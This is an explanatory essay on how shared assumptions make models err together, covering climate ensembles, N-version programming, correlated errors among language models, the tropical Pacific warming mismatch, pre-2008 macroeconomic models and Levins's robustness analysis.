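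*Interdependency in Multimodel Climate Projections* (Boé, 2018) counted how many of the four main components models shared, instead of tracing their whole ancestries. Sharing even one identical component made two models' results measurably closer, both globally and regionally, and no component mattered more than the others. Boé treated components as different only if their major version numbers differed, so versions 4 and 4.5 of a land model counted as the same. Abramowitz and colleagues, who report Boé's findings, consider this a weakness because modelling centres probably don't number their versions consistently.

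### Programs that separate people wrote

Forecasters could prevent copying by asking groups to build their models without contact, but copying isn't the only problem. Software engineers have tested separate development. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the output that most of them agree on. If each program fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two given programs will fail together only once in a million. Engineers used this approach in the Airbus A310, putting two separately written programs in the system that controls its wing flaps.

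Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 student programmers, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. All of them worked from the same specification, which earlier use had cleared of many ambiguities. They were told not to discuss the project with one another but could consult any reference books. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests.

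Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Of the 27, 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases, including six that never failed. But the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and in some cases eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed 1 percent of the time, which is more often than any of them did, independent failures would make eight programs fail on the same case in only about one such experiment in 5,000. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

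Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically why this should be expected. Let θ(x) be the probability that case x defeats a program by a randomly chosen programmer. Two programs written without any contact both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the cases that might come up gives

P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both programs fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over cases and Var the variance. Independence would give only the first term, (E[θ])². A variance can't be negative, so the two programs never fail together less often than independence predicts, and they do so more often whenever some cases are harder than others. The programmers don't have to communicate or make the same kind of slip for this to happen. If one program has failed, the case is probably a hard one, which makes it more likely that the other has failed too.

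The effect can be very large. In each row below, a single program fails in 5,000 cases per million.

| How the difficulty is spread | Two programs fail together, per million cases | Ten fail together, per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| Every case defeats 0.5% of programs | 25 | practically none |
| 1% of cases defeat half of all programs, and the rest defeat none | 2,500 | about 10 |
| 0.5% of cases defeat every program, and the rest defeat none | 5,000 | 5,000 |

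These situations can't be told apart from each program's failure rate alone. Adding programs helps a lot in the first, somewhat in the second and not at all in the third. A projection of rainfall in 2100 is a single case, and a forecaster usually doesn't know whether it is one of the hard ones.

Different cases may be hard for programs built by two different methods, A and B. If θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that programs built by each method fail on a given case, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen case is E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). When the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Diversity is therefore useful when it changes which cases are hard, and adding a second team that uses the same method doesn't change that.

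In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct programs. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In the next million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

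Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that a majority vote failed 131 times per million cases, against 387 for a single program. Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 never failed. In the other 5,452, at least two of the three programs had the same fault. The figures imply that these groups averaged about 416 failures per million cases, which is no better than the average single program.

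Ron and colleagues could tell the good groups from the bad because they had the correct output for every case. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when programs have to be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming they fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million cases, confirming that they fail together only once in a trillion would take trillions of tests. Long-range forecasters also have difficulty testing for independence, because they may not have a single outcome to test against.

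### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Researchers who use language models as a panel of judges often assume that the models are independent, an assumption Pirtle and colleagues criticized in climate science. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four models score the power of state and society in twelve countries over time. Songhori treated the average as the main result because "independent models rarely share the same idiosyncratic error", but also warned that biases in the models' shared training data could distort the scores in the same way across countries.

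*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 15 language models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models erred on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, far more often than if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions.

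Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. The 15 models averaged about 0.75, and the vote beat 11 of them. A user without an answer key might therefore reasonably prefer the vote to a model picked at random, but would be badly wrong to treat it as 15 independent answers.

The questions varied in difficulty, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula requires. All 15 models answered the same 95 questions correctly, and at least 12 models got each of 27 others wrong. Some of the hardest questions were defective. Two were about a document that the models had not received, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A defective question can look just like an error that the models share, but there were too few such questions to explain most of the overlap.

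A natural remedy is to combine models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models from five families. They were interested in how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

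p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the proportion of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second way of reading the models' verdicts it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. These figures come from probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Errors in the models' direct yes-or-no outputs were about as correlated as the probes' errors.

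The formula shows why the gain was so small. Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces that share to 6.8 percent. In the experiment, the models from different families were also slightly less accurate on average, which offset part of the benefit. Replacing a good model with a worse one from another company may therefore increase shared errors.

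### Measuring dependence

Ancestry is the only measure of dependence that a forecaster can apply before seeing any results, but it requires a history of each model's development, and most climate models' source code isn't public. It also misses what modeling groups share without copying, such as theory and tuning data. And because the CCM and ECMWF families contain models with very different sensitivities, a forecaster can't tell from a family tree how much to discount a related model's result.

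Other researchers compare the models' output, for example by calculating the root-mean-square difference (roughly, the average gap) between two models' maps of present-day temperature. This needs no source code, and it detects shared ancestry. When Masson and Knutti grouped climate models by the similarity of their simulated temperature and rainfall, models with components in common tended to fall in the same group. But Pirtle and colleagues object that this approach treats the models as black boxes. Two models may produce the same map through quite different mechanisms, which would make their agreement especially valuable, but this method would count them as dependent.

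A worse problem is that accurate models resemble each other. If two models' temperature maps are each within 1 degree of reality, they can't differ by more than 2 degrees, even if the models were built separately. Two poor models that are each off by 5 degrees could be up to 10 degrees apart. Someone who discounts models for being similar will therefore tend to discount good ones. In the Colombian law test, the four most accurate models, from four different companies, also gave very similar answers. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared competence more than to shared training. Some of that similarity follows from accuracy alone, since two models that each answer 90 percent of the questions correctly must agree on at least 80 percent of them.

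Error correlation avoids this problem because it compares the models' errors rather than their answers. However, it requires known outcomes, and it can also miss the errors that matter most. If every model is 0.5 degrees too warm and otherwise errs independently, an analyst who subtracts each model's average error before calculating the correlation will get zero. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, criticize one well-known method because it removes the average error in this way.

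Correlations between right-or-wrong answers are also easy to misread, because unequal error rates limit how high they can go. Suppose one model is wrong 10 percent of the time, another is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the first makes every error the second makes. Their errors overlap as much as those rates allow, but the correlation is only 0.69.

Many researchers turn dependence into a single figure, the effective number of models. If n models' errors all have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of the n models is as variable as the average of

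n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, for example, 24 models are worth 3.6, and no number of models would be worth more than 4. Researchers also use other methods of calculation. Pennell and Reichler estimated in 2011, from similarities among model errors, that 24 CMIP3 models were worth about eight. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that nine leading language models acting as judges carry about two votes' worth of independent information.

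### What "eight effective models" would imply

Annan and Hargreaves argue that taking such numbers literally would imply too much confidence in the models. Suppose CMIP3 contained eight independent estimates of climate sensitivity, each as likely to be too high as too low. The chance that all eight fall on the same side of the truth would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. The full range of the models' sensitivities, 2.1 to 4.4 degrees, would then contain the true value with more than 99 percent probability. The same would hold for everything else the models calculate. They find this hard to believe, given the limitations that all climate models share.

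The assumption that climate models scatter around the truth is wrong. Their errors have similar geographical patterns, and their average stays biased however many models are included. If the assumption held and the errors were independent, 19 of the CMIP3 models would already fix climate sensitivity at 3.2 degrees, give or take 0.3, with 95 percent confidence. Scientists could then make the estimate as precise as they liked just by building more models, without learning anything new about the climate.

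An effective number of models may describe how fast the models' scatter averages out, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to all be wrong together. In the earlier example of ten models with a possible shared flaw, the error correlation of 0.19 gives an effective number of 3.7 independent models. If the hypothesis is false, all ten are wrong 10 percent of the time, whereas four independent models with the same error rate would all be wrong about 2 percent of the time.

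Annan and Hargreaves propose defining independence as conditional independence given the set of all the models' results with the names removed. They don't condition on the truth because the models are not independent given the truth.

Suppose a researcher has such a set and has to guess which results came from the Japanese model MIROC. With no other information, each model's results seem equally likely to be MIROC's. The researcher then sees the labelled results of a second Japanese model, MRI. MIROC and MRI come from neighbouring institutes and have some common origins, so the researcher may now favour results that resemble MRI's. The two models are dependent for that researcher if seeing MRI's results changes the guess, and independent if it doesn't.

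Annan and Hargreaves tried this on 25 CMIP3 simulations, which included nine pairs of models where both came from the same modelling centre. For each pair, they took one model as known and ranked the unnamed results by their distance from it. They gave the second nearest result half the probability of the nearest, the third nearest a third, and so on. On average, this gave the correct results a probability of about 0.09, against 0.04 for a uniform guess. Models from the same centre are therefore dependent by this definition.

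The definition works well for accurate models that look alike. In the test, one French and one American model had unusually similar temperature maps but no obvious connection. A researcher would have had no reason to predict the resemblance, so the two count as independent. Annan and Hargreaves would not penalize them for it, since both modeling groups may have converged on something true about the climate.

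Awkwardly, whether two models count as independent then depends on what the researcher knows about them. Annan and Hargreaves accept this, writing that "ignorance implies independence". A researcher who doesn't know that two models share code will call them independent. This is consistent with treating probability as a degree of belief, but it makes a finding of independence only as reliable as the researcher's knowledge of how the models were built.

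Annan and Hargreaves make clear that the definition of model independence doesn't use observations of the real climate. Forecasters can use it to identify near-copies that they shouldn't count twice. But models from 20 unconnected centres could all qualify as independent and still leave out the same process.

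## Errors that every model shares and how they come to light

An error that every model shares can pass every test available when the forecast is made. Suppose a population starts at 1 and grows logistically. It grows almost exponentially at first, at a rate of 0.2, and then slows as it approaches a limit of 1,000. Its size at time t is

N(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 999e^(−0.2t))

Several research groups have estimated the growth rate correctly, but none of them knows about the limit, so every group's model is exponential:

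M(t) = e^(0.2t)

| Time | Real population | Every model's answer | How far the models are too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.34 | 7.39 | 0.6% |
| 20 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 5% |
| 30 | 288 | 403 | 40% |
| 40 | 749 | 2,981 | 4 times the real figure |
| 50 | 957 | 22,026 | 23 times the real figure |

Dividing M by N gives 1 + (M − 1)/1,000, so the percentage error grows almost in proportion to the forecast itself. It stays tiny while the population is small compared with the limit, then becomes large. If the groups' counts could be off by 10 percent, they would see no clear sign of the error until about time 23.

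Comparing the models with one another would never reveal the missing limit, because their answers differ only through uncertainty about the growth rate. Suppose the groups' estimates of that rate range from 0.195 to 0.205. At time 20 their answers run from 49 to 60, which includes the real figure of 51.8, but by time 50 they run from about 17,000 to 28,000, while the real figure is 957.

### How a shared error escapes notice

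In this example, every model leaves out whatever stops the growth. Climate models have similar gaps. Conventional ones omit meltwater from the Antarctic ice sheet, as Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy*. This meltwater is one of the suspected causes of recent cooling in the Southern Ocean, but comparing those models with each other cannot show its effect.

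Researchers can also miss an error by testing models on the data they used to fit them. Suppose the groups choose the growth rate that makes an exponential model match the population exactly at time 20. They get 0.1974, and the fitted model is within about 2 percent of the truth at every time up to 20, because the slightly lower growth rate makes up for the missing limit over that period. The fitted model looks better than the original, but at time 50 it is still 20 times too high.

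Two errors in a model can cancel. If a model loses 20% too little sea ice for each degree of global warming but warms 25% too much, its total ice loss will be exactly right, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Something like this may have happened in CMIP5. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CMIP5 models reproduced the observed decline in Arctic sea ice only in runs that warmed more than the real world had. Errors that cancel are hard to remove because correcting only one makes the match with observations worse.

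Finally, even an obvious mismatch between a model and observations can be attributed to chance variation. The real climate has followed only one of the many paths that chance could have produced. In a large ensemble of runs of one model, the 30-year trends in some regions vary widely, and an observed trend anywhere in that range is compatible with the model. A wider range can hide a larger error, so a model with too much natural variation is harder to refute than one with the right amount.

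### The Pacific cooled where the models warmed

Trade winds along the equator in the Pacific push warm surface water west towards Indonesia, while cold water rises in the east. In most climate models, greenhouse gases warm the east more than the west, so the temperature difference between them should already be shrinking, but it has grown. Since 1979 the southeastern tropical Pacific has cooled, and so has the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean.

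Scientists have known about the mismatch for more than two decades. According to *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific* (Aronsohn, 2025), many believed that natural swings were hiding the response to greenhouse gases and that the cold tongue would eventually warm as expected. The climate scientist Richard Seager told Aronsohn that the mismatch had instead grown over 27 years.

Wills et al. (2022) tested whether chance variation could explain the mismatch between modeled and observed sea surface warming, using 598 runs from large ensembles of 16 models for 1979 to 2020. For their maps, they rescaled each model's warming to match the observed global average for the sea surface, so that no model failed just for warming the whole ocean too much. They then measured how far the observed trend at each place was from the models' average, in units of the chance variation within the models.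 If the models were right, about 5 percent of the globe should have been more than two standard deviations away, but 12 percent was.

Neighbouring parts of the ocean warm and cool together, so that figure alone might not prove much. But none of the runs matched both the growth in the Pacific contrast and the Southern Ocean cooling in the team's main dataset. Most models also underestimate how fast the warm pool, the hot region of the western Pacific and eastern Indian Ocean, has warmed relative to the tropical ocean as a whole. The observed ratio is about 1.3, while theirs is close to 1. Only a few runs of a single model came near 1.3. Warm-pool temperatures vary little from decade to decade in the models, so chance is an especially poor explanation for this mismatch.

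Other researchers had found that the models could match the Pacific trends, partly because they looked at different periods. Seager, Sugiura and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Pacific zonal SST gradient trends are outside the range of CMIP6*, avoided this problem by examining every period of 20 years or longer between 1870 and 2023. They compared 14 large ensembles with five observational datasets. None of the models could match the observed trends of 30 years or more that ended in the last ten years.

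Byrne, Seager and Smerdon (2026), in *CMIP6 models cannot capture long-term forced changes in the tropical Pacific*, extended the comparison to 2024, with 337 runs. Some models matched some of the long-term trends, but only because their natural variation was too large and sometimes outweighed a response in the wrong direction. A forecaster who only counted matches would have given those models credit for two errors that cancelled out.

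### Where the models may go wrong

Jiang, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Subsurface Cooling and Sea Surface Temperature Pattern Formation Over the Equatorial Pacific*, studied temperatures below the surface using 11 large ensembles for 1958 to 2022. Subsurface water in the equatorial Pacific has cooled in both the observations and the models. In the real ocean, this cooling is fairly shallow and far enough east for rising water and mixing to carry it to the surface. In most of the models, it is deeper and farther west, and the surface above it warms. Because a warm layer on top of a cold one resists mixing, this warming helps keep the cold water from reaching the surface.

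Across the 11 models, growth in the east–west contrast correlated closely with how far east the cooling was (0.84), but not significantly with how strong it was. These figures are rough because the sample is small. Still, someone who checked only whether they cooled the water below the surface would have concluded that the models were working.

Four of the 11 models showed a growing contrast, though a much weaker one than in the observations. US CLIVAR's *Why tropical Pacific subsurface cooling doesn't surface in climate models*, a short account by Jiang, explains that these models produce the growing contrast for the wrong reason. Their northern and southern hemispheres warm at unrealistically different rates, which creates false winds across the equator that make the contrast grow.

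Kang and colleagues took a different approach and built a much finer model. Their version of ICON, a German climate model, has ocean cells 5 kilometres wide and atmospheric cells 10 kilometres wide. At that scale the modellers could switch off the usual formulas for ocean eddies and for deep storm clouds and let the model simulate both directly. They ran it once through the recent past, and over 1979 to 2014 it reproduced the cooling in both the southeastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean. Its global warming of 0.56 degrees also closely matched the observed amount. Kang and colleagues explain the cooling as follows:

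1. The westerly winds around Antarctica strengthen, by up to 80 percent more in the Pacific sector than elsewhere.
2. Eddies normally carry heat towards the pole across the Antarctic Circumpolar Current, which flows eastward around the continent. As the winds and currents change, the eddies carry less heat across. The current takes the heat into other oceans instead and shifts north, so cold polar water covers a larger area. The Pacific sector therefore cools even though the air is putting more heat into it.
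3. The colder water raises the air pressure above it, which strengthens the winds that blow from the southeast towards the equator. Stronger winds evaporate more water, and this cools the surface further north.
4. When the cooling reaches the coasts of Chile and Peru, more low cloud forms over the colder water. The cloud reflects sunlight and cools the water further.
5. The cooling reaches the equator and spreads west along it.

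Conventional models are likely to fail at two of these steps. Their ocean cells are too large to resolve the eddies, and in most of them low cloud responds too weakly to colder water. Limited computing power therefore led separate groups to make the same mistake.

### What a single run cannot settle

Kang and colleagues had only one historical run of ICON, so they couldn't tell how much of its match with observations was luck. Fewer than ten of 714 conventional runs came close to the combined trend in two observational datasets. If ICON were no different from the conventional models, a single run would have had at most about a 1.3 percent chance of coming that close. That is fairly good evidence that ICON is different, but it is weaker if one counts the other attempts. Kang and colleagues cite an analysis of seven other high-resolution models that did not consistently remove the mismatch,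 possibly because some of their grids were still too coarse for the eddies. If each of the eight models had a 1.3 percent chance of matching the trend, the chance that at least one would match it is about 10 percent.

They also ran ICON for 110 years with conditions fixed at those of 1950, to see how large a trend chance alone could produce. The cooling in the historical run was just inside the range that covered 95 percent of the trends. But 110 years contains only about three separate 36-year periods, so this is a rough guide to how rare such cooling is. More historical runs from different starting states would be a better test.

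A single run also cannot show which of ICON's features mattered, because the finer grid changed the eddies, the clouds and the shape of the Andes together. Kang and colleagues think the cooling probably began in the Southern Ocean, but they acknowledge that influences run in both directions and that only more targeted experiments could identify the trigger. ICON also has errors of its own, including an equatorial Pacific that is too cold, which may be why the simulated cooling spreads too far west.

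### Could it still be chance?

The case for chance rests mainly on a natural, decades-long oscillation in the Pacific. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming*, a 2024 paper, reports that a few CMIP6 runs reproduce the observed trend in the eastern tropical Pacific from 1970 to 2022. Large ensembles of runs from a single model also cover much of the range found across all the models. On this view, the observed trend was one of the less likely outcomes.

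The share of model runs that match observations depends on the measure. Simpson and colleagues used the east–west contrast from 1979 to 2023 and found that one of 495 runs matched the average of an observational dataset. Only 20 runs, or 4 percent, matched even the lowest estimate in that dataset. In *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends*, Planton, Vialard and colleagues (2026) found that about 5 percent of runs matched after they corrected for the rarity of certain extreme events in the models.

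A mismatch with a probability of 5 percent can still occur by chance. Simpson and colleagues warn that researchers who check enough variables, regions and periods will find some mismatches this way, and that a mismatch is probably easier to publish than a success. This objection would be stronger if the Pacific mismatch had faded as more data came in. Kang and colleagues note that after 2014 the cooling weakened north of the equator but continued in the southeastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, so chance may explain the northern part of the mismatch better than the southern part.

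All these percentages also depend on the models' estimates of chance variation. If the real Pacific varies more from decade to decade than the simulated one, the observed trend is less surprising, but the models then share an error in their natural variation instead of in their response to greenhouse gases. Lin and Watanabe (2026), in *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy in the tropical Pacific warming pattern*, doubt that too little variation is the explanation, because some models produce a wide range of trends centred on the wrong value.

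Statistical methods that learn from the models can't resolve the dispute either. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) describes one that attributes the Pacific cooling to natural variation, but the method would also label as natural any response to greenhouse gases that the models miss.

It seems unlikely that the models are right about both the response and the variation and that their mismatch with the real world is just chance. It is much less clear which process they get wrong. Lin and Watanabe blame a faulty link with the Atlantic. In the observations, a warmer North Atlantic goes with a northward shift of the tropical rain belt and stronger winds over the central and eastern equatorial Pacific, which cool the water. In MIROC6, a Japanese model, the rain belt does not shift. When Lin and Watanabe replaced the model's Atlantic-related temperature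 pattern with the observed one, the share of its trends that reached the observed value rose from 0 to 3 percent, and to 14.2 percent when they also removed a suspect trend from the model's natural Pacific oscillation.

Nine other models had a similar fault in the Atlantic-related pattern. Part of the improvement follows from the method, though, because Lin and Watanabe took the replacement pattern from observations that include the trend they wanted to explain. *Heating the land cools the eastern and equatorial Pacific* (2026) suggests another possible explanation, that models may underestimate how much more the land warms than the sea. Several of these explanations could be partly true.

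### What the error does to forecasts

The mismatch does not show that the eastern Pacific will keep cooling. Stuivenvolt-Allen and Fedorov (2026), in *Background trade winds and climate sensitivity control the eastern equatorial Pacific warming*, report that models robustly project extra warming there by late this century. Wills's team also expected the region to warm eventually, partly because of evidence from past climates. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Researchers Identify Three Phases of Climate Change in the Tropical Pacific* describes 280 runs of a conventional model in which such cooling can be understood as one phase of the response to rising carbon dioxide. The models could therefore be right about late-century warming even if they are wrong about the next few decades.

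Stuivenvolt-Allen and Fedorov also found that the east–west contrast decreases more in models with stronger trade winds and higher climate sensitivity. Using realistic values of both, they narrowed the range of the projected decrease under high emissions from about 0.25–2.5 degrees to 0.16–1.12 degrees. This method corrects for differences among their 25 models but not for a process that all 25 leave out, so the new range may be too narrow.

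The tropical Pacific influences rainfall and winds around the world, so model errors there matter to planners far away. When Thomas, Kang and colleagues (2026) forced models to follow the observed Pacific temperatures in *Climate impacts of tropical Pacific SST trends in boreal winter*, the models' temperature and rainfall trends improved in South Asia, southern Africa and the Americas. East Africa has been getting drier, which Seager and colleagues attribute to temperature trends in the Indian and Pacific oceans. Models miss the drying and project a wetter future. A water planner there who relied on the models' agreement could prepare for the wrong problem, at least for the next few decades.

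### Macroeconomic models without banks

Economists had a similar experience in 2008 with forecasts that looked only months ahead. In *The Diversity of Forecasts from Macroeconomic Models of the U.S. Economy*, Wieland and Wolters (2011) compared six models' forecasts around the five US recessions between 1980 and 2009 with forecasts by Federal Reserve staff and other professionals. They gave each model only the data available at the time. On average the models came surprisingly close to the professionals in accuracy, and they disagreed among themselves about as much as the professionals did. Yet neither the models nor the professionals predicted how sharply output would fall at the end of 2008.

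Most of the models that central banks used before the crisis had no banks that could fail. Households and firms could borrow at the central bank's interest rate or something close to it, so in these models a collapse in lending could not cause a recession or make one worse. Economists knew from the 1930s that this could happen, and some had built models in which lenders charge more when borrowers' finances weaken. But modellers usually fitted their equations to American data from after the Second World War, which contained no banking crisis on that scale. Leaving out the banks reduced the models' accuracy on these data only slightly, just as leaving out the limit only slightly reduces the exponential models' accuracy before time 20.

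### How the errors came to light

Longer records made the Pacific error much harder to dismiss. If a climate variable fluctuates independently from year to year, doubling the length of the record reduces the uncertainty in its trend by a factor of about 2.8. Oscillations that last for decades make this gain smaller, which is one reason the Pacific dispute has lasted so long. Simpson and colleagues argue that climate scientists can now test modelled trends properly, because satellite records are more than 45 years long, the warming has grown, and large ensembles show how much of a trend could be due to chance.

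New observations can also show that an apparent error in the models is not real. Early studies found the tropics expanding much faster than in climate models, but most of that gap disappeared when researchers used better data and measures and allowed for chance variation. Extreme winter cold also seemed to be increasing in the northern hemisphere, which models did not show, but the apparent increase came from changes in which places had measurements. Simpson and colleagues therefore recommend checking several datasets and comparing models with observations on exactly the same terms before concluding that the models are wrong.

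Longer records and better data could show that the models were wrong about the Pacific, but not why. ICON's results pointed to a possible reason, because its builders had removed a simplification that the other models shared. Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2015) did something similar for 2008 in *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*. They used a type of model that was available before the crisis, in which the cost of borrowing depends on borrowers' finances. Given data up to the last months of 2008, when financial stress had jumped, the model predicted a sharp contraction with only a modest fall in inflation. It had not predicted the financial stress itself, so a forecaster using it a year earlier would still have missed the crisis.

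## Changing the assumptions to see whether a result survives

In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins proposed a way to find out which of a model's assumptions its results depend on. A faithful model of several interacting species might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Ecologists therefore have to simplify, which makes it hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins suggested studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they lead to similar results, ecologists have a "robust theorem" that depends little on the details of any one model. Levins wrote, "Hence our truth is the intersection of independent lies." *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* connects the phrase with old advice to left-wing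 readers of mainstream newspapers to look for the truth where the papers' independent lies intersected.

Philosophers call this method robustness analysis. A modeller states the result exactly, separates the core assumptions from the simplifications, and replaces the simplifications one by one, checking each time whether the result still follows. The developers of the high-resolution climate model ICON instead changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell which change had produced the Pacific cooling.

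Levins also gave an example of a result that doesn't survive. One can derive from the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, that species that can multiply faster (a higher r) have smaller average populations. A quite different model, of many predators and prey with no upper limit K, gives the same result. But suppose an outside predator also removes a fraction p of the population per unit of time. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800. Levins concluded that the original claim was too fragile to assert as a biological fact.

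### A poison that kills predators and prey

The standard example of a robust result concerns a poison that kills two species, one of which eats the other. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. In the simplest model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently,

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

where r is the growth rate of the prey without predators, a is the rate at which each predator catches prey, b is the number of new predators that result from each prey caught, and m is the predators' death rate. The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Their averages over a cycle equal the equilibrium values, at which neither population changes:

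V = m/(ab) and P = r/a

A poison that kills both species at rate e lowers the growth rate of the prey to r − e and raises the death rate of the predators to m + e. The averages become

V = (m + e)/(ab) and P = (r − e)/a

so there are more prey and fewer predators than before. This is the Volterra principle. It holds because predators need enough prey to replace the predators that die. When the poison kills more of them, they need more prey to keep their numbers steady. Volterra wanted to explain why predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic during the First World War. Fishing kills both predators and prey, so a wartime drop in fishing should have had the opposite effect to a poison.

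The model assumes, unrealistically, that prey without predators would multiply forever. To remove this assumption, replace rV with r(1 − V/K)V, where K is the largest number of prey that the environment can support. With the poison, the equilibrium is now

V = (m + e)/(ab) and P = [r(1 − V/K) − e]/a

The number of prey is the same as before. The number of predators still falls as e rises, because V rises and e is subtracted. But the endless cycles disappear, and the populations settle to their equilibrium. The cycles therefore depended on leaving out the limit, but the Volterra principle didn't. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) works through both models and a third in which each predator can eat only a limited amount. In the third model too, the poison increases the number of prey relative to predators.

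### An assumption that matters

All three models assume that predators don't get in each other's way. Suppose instead that they fight over territory, so that each additional predator raises the death rate of all predators by q. This adds a term −qP² to the predators' equation, and the equilibrium number of prey becomes

V = [m + qr/a + (1 − q/a)e] / [ab + qr/(aK)]

The poison now increases the number of prey only if q is smaller than a. If q is larger, prey become scarcer, because the poison leaves fewer predators and the survivors benefit so much from the extra room that they can get by on fewer prey. The table shows the effect of a poison with e = 0.1 when r = 0.5, a = 0.01, b = 0.1, m = 0.3 and, where there is a limit on prey, K = 1,000.

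| Model | Prey, before and after the poison | Predators, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 300 → 400 | 50 → 40 |
| Limit on prey | 300 → 400 | 35 → 20 |
| Limit on prey, predators compete weakly (q = 0.005) | 440 → 480 | 28 → 16 |
| Limit on prey, predators compete strongly (q = 0.02) | 650 → 600 | 17.5 → 10 |

*Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (Lehtinen 2026) calls the principle "somewhat robust" to changes in this assumption, which fits these results. The last row also shows why the modeller has to state the result exactly. The number of prey falls in that row, so "prey increase" does not hold in all four models. "Prey increase relative to predators" does, because the number of prey per predator rises even there, from 37 to 60.

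The dose matters too. In the second model, a poison with e above about 0.23 wipes out the predators, and any further increase only kills prey. At e = 0.4, 200 prey remain, fewer than the 300 before the poison.

### Can false models confirm anything?

Orzack and Sober made the best-known objection to Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993). As Weisberg reconstructs it, a scientist whose models all imply a result R knows that at least one of them is true, knows that all of them are false, or doesn't know either way. If one is true, R must be true. Otherwise, the models' agreement is no evidence for R. But scientists turn to robustness analysis because all their models are simplified, and therefore false. They also compare the models with one another rather than with data, so Orzack and Sober thought that Levins was proposing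 a way to confirm claims without observation.

The exponential population models from the previous section illustrate the problem. They all leave out the limit on growth, so they agree on a forecast that is far too high. But the argument shows only that agreement among false models doesn't guarantee a true result. Agreement is still evidence for a result if its likelihood ratio is above 1, meaning the models are more likely to agree on the result if it is true than if it is false.

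Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, agreed that all models are partly false but maintained that an inference is more reliable when several models support it. He denied having offered this as a substitute for observation. Scientists use observations to choose the core of their models and decide which variations are plausible, and later test the predictions. The purpose of looking for robust results was to find out "how much we can get away with not knowing". Levins also warned that a more detailed model isn't always more realistic. A model in which plants need "nutrients" is realistic enough, but one that names only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen doesn't matter.

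Weisberg, a philosopher, defended Levins by restating what a robustness analysis finds. He agrees with Orzack and Sober about an arbitrary set of models. But a modeller who finds a common result can look for the structure that produces it in each model, then state a conditional linking that structure to the result. For the poison, the conditional is that if predator numbers depend mostly on the growth rate of the prey, and prey numbers mostly on the death rate of the predators, then, other things being equal, a general poison will increase the prey and reduce the predators. The modeller then has to say what the mathematics stands for in the real world and find out under which conditions the structure fails to produce the result, such as strong competition among predators.

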